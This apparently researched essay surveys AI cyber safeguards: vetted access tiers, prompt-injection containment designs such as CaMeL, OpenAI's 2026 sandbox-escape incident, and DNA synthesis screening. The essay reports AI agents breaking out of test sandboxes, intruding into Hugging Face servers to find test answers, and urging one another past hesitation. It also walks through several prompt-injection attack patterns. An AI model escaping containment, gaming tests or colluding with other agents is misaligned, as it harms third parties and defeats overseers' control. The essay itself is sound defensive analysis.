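An individual must show a government photo ID and describe the intended work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs independent proof that it does this kind of work, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with offensive security certificates, and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

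These documents show who the applicants are and whether they do security work. They are weaker evidence that an applicant has permission to attack a particular system. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance, but Anthropic can hardly check every approval. Organisations also attest to their own security controls, such as multi-factor login.

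Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so the usual biology filters still apply to an approved penetration tester. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including requests for help with extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that the safeguards will still sometimes block approved users from doing permitted work.

The programme relies on records to catch people who pass the vetting and then misbehave. By default, Anthropic keeps the data of everyone enrolled and requires that its staff can review conversations flagged by automated monitoring, though some organisations are exempt from retention. In June, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for Mythos-class models in general and said it would log each time a person viewed the data.

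Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Passing the access on to customers without approval is also grounds for removal. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its number of seats in the upper two tiers automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

### OpenAI's tiers and GPT-6 Cyber

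OpenAI began vetting security users in February, before Anthropic announced Glasswing, through a pilot launched alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was putting less effort into restricting what models can do and more into verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

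The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also covers advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. The table shows what OpenAI unlocked in each tier as of late November 2026. "Standard" means the safeguards that apply to every user.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
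| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because of what malicious users could do with it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test setup. On its own scale, OpenAI rates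 the model's cyber capability "Critical", a step above GPT-5.6 Cyber's "High" rating.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help keep an honest tester's agent out of other people's networks, but it helps much less against a dishonest user, who can claim that the victim's network is in scope.

In April, OpenAI was more open than Anthropic. By late November, this had partly reversed for people working alone. They can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes the newest Mythos models, though not for exploit development. At OpenAI, they can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which leaves refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra unchanged and doesn't include the specialised cyber models.

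OpenAI also sets technical conditions for using GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest model. It verifies an organisation's security setup before granting access, and it accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

### Giving defenders the result but not the model

Vetting is slow, and most people who need secure software don't need direct access to a model that can hack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an alternative in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code but can't give it other instructions. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs. Anthropic reasons that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly.

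A list of flaws also helps attackers, so this arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own. That is hard to guarantee for open-source code, which anyone can copy. But the scanner only describes weaknesses, so a customer who misuses it has to write the exploit with some other tool.

### The burden on small defenders

Large companies have compliance staff, audited security programmes and lawyers to fill in applications, but the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source software in those companies' products often have none of these. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects firms that can afford it and leaves independent maintainers exposed to automated discovery tools.

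Both companies have responded with credits and a simpler route for individuals. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits, and nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure can apply through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is also short compared with the time many repairs take.

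But credits don't help someone who can't pass the checks for the higher tiers. A tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, no matter how strong their record is. Credits also don't help people who won't hand over identity documents, since OpenAI checks individual applicants' identities and whether they use hardware security keys, which are physical devices that protect a login.

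Data retention also creates a risk, because a defender's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws that someone who broke into the provider's records could exploit. Anthropic plans to let customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, which reduces that risk but doesn't help volunteers who have no cloud account.

Vetting is also hard to scale. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. Reviewing even 100,000 applications at one hour each would take 50 full-time reviewers about a year. A programme of that size therefore has to depend on automated checks, which determined impostors can study.

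### Stolen and shared accounts

Vetting establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it. In April, within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using the model, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had accessed the model through a vendor's systems.

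The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If 200 organisations each gave 25 people access, and each of those 5,000 users had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having their account stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 39%.

Most of the technical conditions in both programmes address this problem. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login methods in the upper tiers and will require them for Defense Access from 15 December. It is also phasing out long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who copies them. These measures should make theft rarer and shorten the time a thief can use an account. Monitoring is also easier than it is with the general public, because an approved team has stated its purpose and a sudden change in its work stands out. A dishonest employee whose work resembles the team's normal testing would be much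 harder to notice.

A stolen login also does less damage than stolen weights. The provider can cancel the login, while nobody can recall a copied model.

### Company power over who may defend themselves

If these models give defenders an advantage, the company that controls access decides which defenders get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company in this position could favour its customers, shut out a competitor's security team, or refuse a group that its government dislikes.

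Published criteria make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge, and the October tiers are a clear improvement on selection by invitation. But Anthropic still decides who meets its criteria, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic, after seven days. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body from the public and private sectors might eventually be the right place for large projects of this kind. Such a body could also hear appeals, though it would need access to evidence that companies prefer to keep secret.

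Restrictions can also be hidden from the users they affect. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. Users who are openly refused can apply for access or go elsewhere, but those who unknowingly get worse help have no reason to do either. A defender who unknowingly gets worse help might wrongly conclude that a piece of software is safe.

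The concern about power remains even when the government is involved. Its involvement may keep a company from acting alone, but the June export controls also cut off foreign defenders overnight, including members of Glasswing. Countries that rely on American models for their security have to consider that this could happen again.

### How much time open weights leave

Vetting, like any safeguard on a provider's servers, doesn't affect someone running an open-weight model privately. Once one developer publishes the weights of a model equivalent to the restricted ones, attackers can download them, while honest customers of the other companies still have to verify their identity.

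The Amazon incident shows that some of the help the safeguards withheld was already available from other models. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws that Fable 5 had identified, several less capable ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Every model tested could also write the one exploit in Amazon's report. For tasks at this level, the safeguards kept almost nothing from attackers while inconveniencing honest programmers.

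The best open-weight models trail further behind on harder work. Britain's AI Security Institute put their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counting from April 2026, that lag alone would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend, by Epoch AI's estimate, so if open models keep following the trend at the same distance, they would reach its level between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough, since Epoch AI's interval alone spans ten months, but it is close to Anthropic's forecast in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

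What such a delay is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. Suppose that after someone finds a flaw, owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. After *T* months, the share still vulnerable is

2^(−*T*/2)

or about 18% after five months and 1.6% after a year. If repairs take three times as long, the figures are 56% and 25%. A head start of some months can therefore prevent most of the damage where people repair software promptly, and very little in a hospital that runs the same equipment for a decade. Defenders also have to find the flaws before the clock starts, which is a reason to admit many of them early.

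Restrictions should also loosen as the capability spreads, because once it is widely available they burden only the people who obey them. OpenAI's table roughly follows this pattern, with fewer refusals for Blue users on older and less capable models and stricter conditions on the newest. Anthropic moved in the same direction in October, when it opened Mythos models to verified individuals six months after limiting the first one to about fifty organisations.

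## Containing an AI agent that has been deceived

Vetting users can't stop a prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions come from an email or web page that an honest user's agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, traces such attacks to a basic weakness of language models, which can't reliably tell instructions they should follow from text they should only read. In an early test it cites, planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4.

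Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or try to filter them out. Both methods depend on a model's judgment of text that an attacker wrote. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences and found that such judgment can fail badly against attackers who adapt to the defence. Containment instead limits what a deceived model can do.

### Separating the plan from the data

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent into two models. One makes the plan and can use tools, such as sending email or opening files, but never sees untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it has three parts:

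- The planner, a language model, sees the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
- The reader, also a language model, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted material when the program calls for it.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It records where every value came from and who may read it.

These records, called capabilities, stay with the data. If the program combines several values, the result must carry the restrictions of all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built an extension to CaMeL, use a simple version of this rule in which each value has a level of distrust:

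level(result) = max(level(*x*₁), level(*x*₂), …, level(*x*ₖ))

A sentence that mixes the user's own words with a line from a stranger's email is therefore as untrusted as the stranger's line.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the address in Dana's email. The planner writes a program with four steps:

1. Find Dana's latest email.
2. Have the reader extract an email address from it.
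3. Open the meeting notes.
4. Send the notes to that address.

The planner finishes the program before any component opens the email. At step 1, the interpreter stores the email and labels it as untrusted. At step 2, the reader sees the whole text, including anything an attacker has planted, but it must return an email address, which the interpreter also labels as untrusted. At step 3, the interpreter labels the notes with a list of people who may read them. Before step 4, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the action based on the tool, its inputs and their labels.

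If the email contains a planted instruction to delete the user's files, it may mislead the reader, but the reader can't delete anything and the program has no step that does. A planted line that gives the attacker's address as Dana's is more dangerous, because the agent still follows the planner's program exactly but sends the notes to the attacker, unless the policy stops step 4.

A good policy is hard to write here because the user has let whoever wrote the email choose the recipient. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids sending a direct message to any recipient taken from an untrusted source. For email, this rule would block both the attack and the honest request. Requiring the recipient to be on the notes' list of readers would work if Dana is a colleague on the list but fail if she is a new client. The system could also ask the user to confirm an unfamiliar address, but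 this helps only if the user reads it carefully.

### What CaMeL guarantees

The central guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having this property if a program based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information determines which tools the agent calls and in what order. CaMeL's structure provides it because the planner never reads the planted text, so how persuasive the text is makes no difference.

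The program may contain branches, and untrusted data can affect which one the agent takes. If the program says to text the user when an email is urgent, an attacker can trigger that message by making an email look urgent, but can't add a step that the planner left out.

CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter checks each tool call against the policies. Somebody has to write those policies, and any action they don't forbid will go ahead. False content can still reach the user despite both guarantees. If a supplier lies about its prices in a report, the agent's summary will repeat the lie and the user may act on it, even though the agent did only what the user asked.

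The tracking can also have gaps. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands point out that CaMeL has no formal proof that its labels catch every flow of information. They found that CaMeL labels a value when the program changes it, but a value left unchanged can also reveal a secret. For example, if a program changes a marker only when an account balance is low, an unchanged marker shows that the balance is high, yet it carries no label. The attacker can't write the program directly, which limits the danger.

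Garby and colleagues built an alternative system with a computer-checked proof that secrets can't leak through the labels in this way. The proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The system lets a developer deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, but only through an explicit command that an auditor can find.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as that the agent must resolve every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the entire program before it runs. If some path through the program would break a rule, the extension sends that path back to the planner, which tries again. The extension also rejects some safe programs because it doesn't calculate exactly how many times a loop will run.

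### How many tasks the agent can still do

Security of this kind can make an agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in which some of the material contains planted attacks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6% for attacks of this kind, by the same calculation as for FAR.AI's random search. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the rival system completed 59.

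*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is much more favourable, reporting that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Part of the difference may come from the test setup, since the SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it. Policy checks also matter. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed, so a high score without them reflects any performance lost by separating the two models, but not the performance lost by controlling where data may go.

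The planner's ability also matters, because it has to write a complete program for handling material it can't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in a version of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that the loss of usefulness tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

Better planning won't help with every task. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, the planner can't write the steps without knowing the email's contents. The user wants the email to direct the agent, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The user would have to name the permitted actions in advance or approve the email's instructions after reading them.

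Some of CaMeL's drop in task completion seems avoidable, though. Garby and colleagues' agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Dividing permissions between agents

A developer can also use a much simpler rule: never give one agent all three of the permissions an attacker generally needs to steal private data through it. These are reading text the attacker can influence, accessing the data, and sending something out. An agent that reads web pages and sends email but can't open private files has little worth stealing. An agent that reads private files and strangers' emails but can only save drafts can't send the files to anyone.

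This rule is easy to check and doesn't require tracking individual values. But the request about Dana's email needs all three permissions, so the rule forbids it even when the email is genuine. The rule also doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. An agent with no private data could still send insulting messages in the user's name.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that splitting permissions among several agents can fail to contain a deceived agent, even when CaMeL protects every agent. Their system had one agent that read a database, another that sent messages, and a coordinator that assigned them work. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database caused the messaging agent to also email the summary to an outsider.

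The database agent and the coordinator had followed their original programs, and the coordinator had labelled the summary as untrusted. But the label was lost when the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated everything in that request as coming from its user.

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data separately, so that the next agent's planner sees only the instructions. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with this separation. An attacker who targets the handover between agents might do far better than the 0.2% average suggests. The simple rule about permissions has the same weakness, so a developer has to apply it to the whole group of agents that can pass text to one another.

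### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks to language model applications. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that the defences tested so far reduce the risk but are not a general solution. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed set of rules can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

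One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email can deceive the agent without containing a hidden command. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real. The agent will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores such claims and pay fraudulent ones if it accepts them. More generally, an attacker can always invent a situation that would justify the action they want.

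Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue this informally, and their argument depends on the agent having no way to check the claim. If the company keeps approvals in a database that outsiders can't change, the agent can look up the claimed approval there. But many claims have no such record. Another of their examples is an email saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A stranger can easily invent that, and an agent may be unable to verify it in time.

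In their experiments, a fixed set of attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that kept adjusting the false context succeeded 96.7% of the time. When detectors for planted instructions had to tell emails with false claims of authority from neutral ones, two did little better than guessing and one did worse. The detectors had little chance of doing well because they saw only the email, not what the user had authorised. A company's filter has the same limitation if it scans incoming mail without looking at the user's instructions.

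Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection therefore depends on what the term covers. CaMeL's design can prevent planted text from adding new steps to a single agent's program. If the term also covers false claims that lead an agent to misuse a step it was supposed to take, eliminating it would require an agent that nobody can deceive.

### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

Every form of containment also assumes that the software enforcing it is secure. An agent that can hack may be able to attack the interpreter, the permission system or the network barrier directly. OpenAI's models did something like this in July 2026 while being tested on their hacking ability. Nobody had planted instructions for them, but the incident severely tested whether containment works when an agent's own behaviour goes wrong.

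According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and, primarily, an internal research model of similar scale. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. The sandboxes were meant to block internet access, but they let the agents install software packages through a shared internal service.

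The agents exploited weaknesses in that service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. They then looked for answers to their tests on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

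Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find the message board.

Agents also influenced one another, much as planted text influences an agent that reads email. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Within six minutes, another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

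A sandbox that would almost certainly contain one agent may fail to contain thousands. If a tester runs each of 898 tasks ten times, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 59%. The message board increased the risk, because an agent that found a way out could share it with the others.

The incident doesn't show how often OpenAI's public products would behave this way. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) notes that Anthropic also discovered similar incidents.

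### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Its technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
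| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff linked it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of the shared service | They took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity again | Staff investigated and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

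Green also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without repairing a publicly known flaw in its operating system.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, eight days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. A response within a day could have prevented the break-in. The June alert shows that detection alone isn't enough, because the people who received it still had to decide whether aggressive behaviour in a hacking test was a reason to stop the test.

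OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security goal, since no single control should be assumed fully reliable. The shared service shows the danger of relying on one. It connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and had internet access, so breaking it defeated the sandboxes' isolation both from each other and from the internet.

### Offline training, monitoring and shutdown

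In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes and a network in which compromising one service should not by itself give an agent internet access. It also describes a new monitoring cascade for research models that use tools, in which activation probes pass anything suspicious to automated investigators.

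OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the mistake made in June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored, far more than the roughly 1% Anthropic reports for the classifiers that guard its chatbots.

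Isolation soon failed again despite the new controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time, detection by OpenAI's monitors led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

OpenAI then decided to keep its most capable models off the internet throughout training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day in October, describes offline environments behind several layers of isolation. The company used its strongest models to attack these barriers and found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between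 tasks that should have been isolated.

According to EconoTimes, by November OpenAI's system automatically paused work if a research model reached the internet. A tool called Control Room could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room became unavailable, the output of the most capable research models also stopped, so an agent couldn't keep running by disabling the tool. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it did not claim that its new environments were unbreakable. California sued the company that month over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

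Offline environments work for training because a developer can copy in the material a model needs, but an agent that has to read and answer today's email needs a live connection. OpenAI gives employees access to models that can use the internet and company systems once those models have passed further tests. Fast shutdown helps more against slow attacks. The break-in at Hugging Face took days, so stopping the agents within a minute of detection could have prevented most of it. A deceived assistant can send private notes to a stranger in under a second, so a safeguard has to check the message before it is sent.

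## DNA synthesis screening, software patching and defences outside the model

Containment can limit what an AI agent does, but not what a person does after reading a model's answer. However, the answer alone isn't enough to cause harm. Someone who wants to spread a disease also needs biological material and a laboratory, and someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers needs a flaw that the hospital hasn't repaired. Suppliers can refuse to sell the material, and the hospital can repair the flaw. These defences work whether the attacker learned the method from a well-guarded chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

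### What a later check adds

In the earlier safety-case example, 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, and an AI assistant's help raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If a fraction *f* of them get that help, and a later check stops a fraction *d* of the attacks that would have succeeded, the number of successful attacks per year is

*N* × (1 − *d*) × [*p*₀ + *f*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)]

| Defence | Successful attacks per year |
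|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Safeguards that keep 90% of attackers from getting the assistant's help | 1.9 |
| A later check that stops 90% of attacks | 1 |
| Both | 0.19 |

Safeguards on the assistant can't bring the total below one successful attack a year, because that many would succeed without any AI. The later check reduces that baseline too. The last row assumes that the assistant can't help attackers get round the check. If it can, a jailbreak weakens both defences.

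A later check is most useful at a chokepoint, a step that most routes to a harm must pass through. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz call DNA synthesis a key chokepoint because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein.

### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists can order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence they want. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that suppliers make before shipping it. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated purpose is plausible. The second check is necessary because vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.

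Screening software catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one already in the database. AI tools for protein design make screening less reliable because they can generate proteins with a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used such tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer. They sent the sequences to four synthesis companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. A White House biosecurity official advised the researchers not to circulate their paper.

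Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025) that thousands of redesigned protein variants had got past DNA synthesis screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a patch, and the updated software caught many more of the variants, but not all.

A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), tested whether the patched software could also recognise short pieces of such designs. It ran pieces of 5,505 redesigned proteins through four screening programs. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) without further changes. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous pieces and the other flagged many harmless ones, though newer versions of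 both did better.

The researchers scored the programs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing. On 50-nucleotide pieces, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a program would score 0.8 if it caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. It would score 0.5 if it caught 75% and wrongly flagged 25%. The real test had about five times as many dangerous designs as harmless ones, so these rates are only a rough guide.

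The results may somewhat overstate the programs' performance, because the researchers used only designs that at least three of the four programs had already recognised at full length. However, a design that evades the software may not work as a protein. Wittmann and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that it is hard with current design tools to change a sequence enough to evade the updated software without destroying the protein's function. They expect this protection to weaken as the tools improve.

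*Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a DNA sequence would do, regardless of which known sequences it resembles, starting with toxins as the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues found no program of this kind ready for use. A short piece of DNA may not contain enough information to reveal its function, so the software might also need information about the customer and other orders.

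### Slower and more expensive attempts

DNA screening is a classifier that faces adaptive attackers, so it shares some weaknesses with the filters around a language model. It can miss a threat nobody anticipated, and making it stricter blocks more honest customers. But attackers learn how to evade it much more slowly. A jailbreaker can send hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, while each DNA order requires money, a customer's name, a delivery address and a wait. A suspicious order may also lead to an investigation.

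Goals that the funder Sentinel Bio has proposed for 2030 give an idea of how much this matters. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If we treat the second figure as the chance that a screening supplier recognises a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a

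0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

chance of detection. The chance of placing three such orders undetected is about 2%.

A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen orders can avoid screening by using them, just as an attacker who can choose among AI models will pick the one that is easiest to jailbreak. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would fill an order.

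### Who the screening rules cover

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy to replace a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
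- Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated attacks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

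The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it can undercut competitors that do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). She adds that there are ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see all of it.

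The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants lawmakers to merge two pending bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Until a law passes, the rules depend on an executive policy that a later president can change.

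Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation on screening. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises these efforts, and the American one, for still concentrating on known pathogens. The American rules have no force abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that they may still spread screening to other countries, because foreign suppliers will want access to American customers. Suppliers without American customers have less incentive to screen, and a malicious buyer would look for one of them.

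### Finding software flaws before attackers do

An attacker who gets hacking help from a model must still find a computer with an unpatched flaw. Project Glasswing was meant to get such flaws patched before attackers had a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025.

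Defenders had little time, however. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Claude Fable 5. Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with the model, then released the weights publicly. The release came less than five months after Glasswing began, in line with the four-to-seven-month lag that the AI Security Institute had measured for earlier open models. But CyberGym measures how well models work with known flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in writing exploits, so GLM-5.3 may still have trailed Mythos Preview in that skill.

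### The ledger of flaws

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
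| Fix released | 629 |

A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a much less favourable count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

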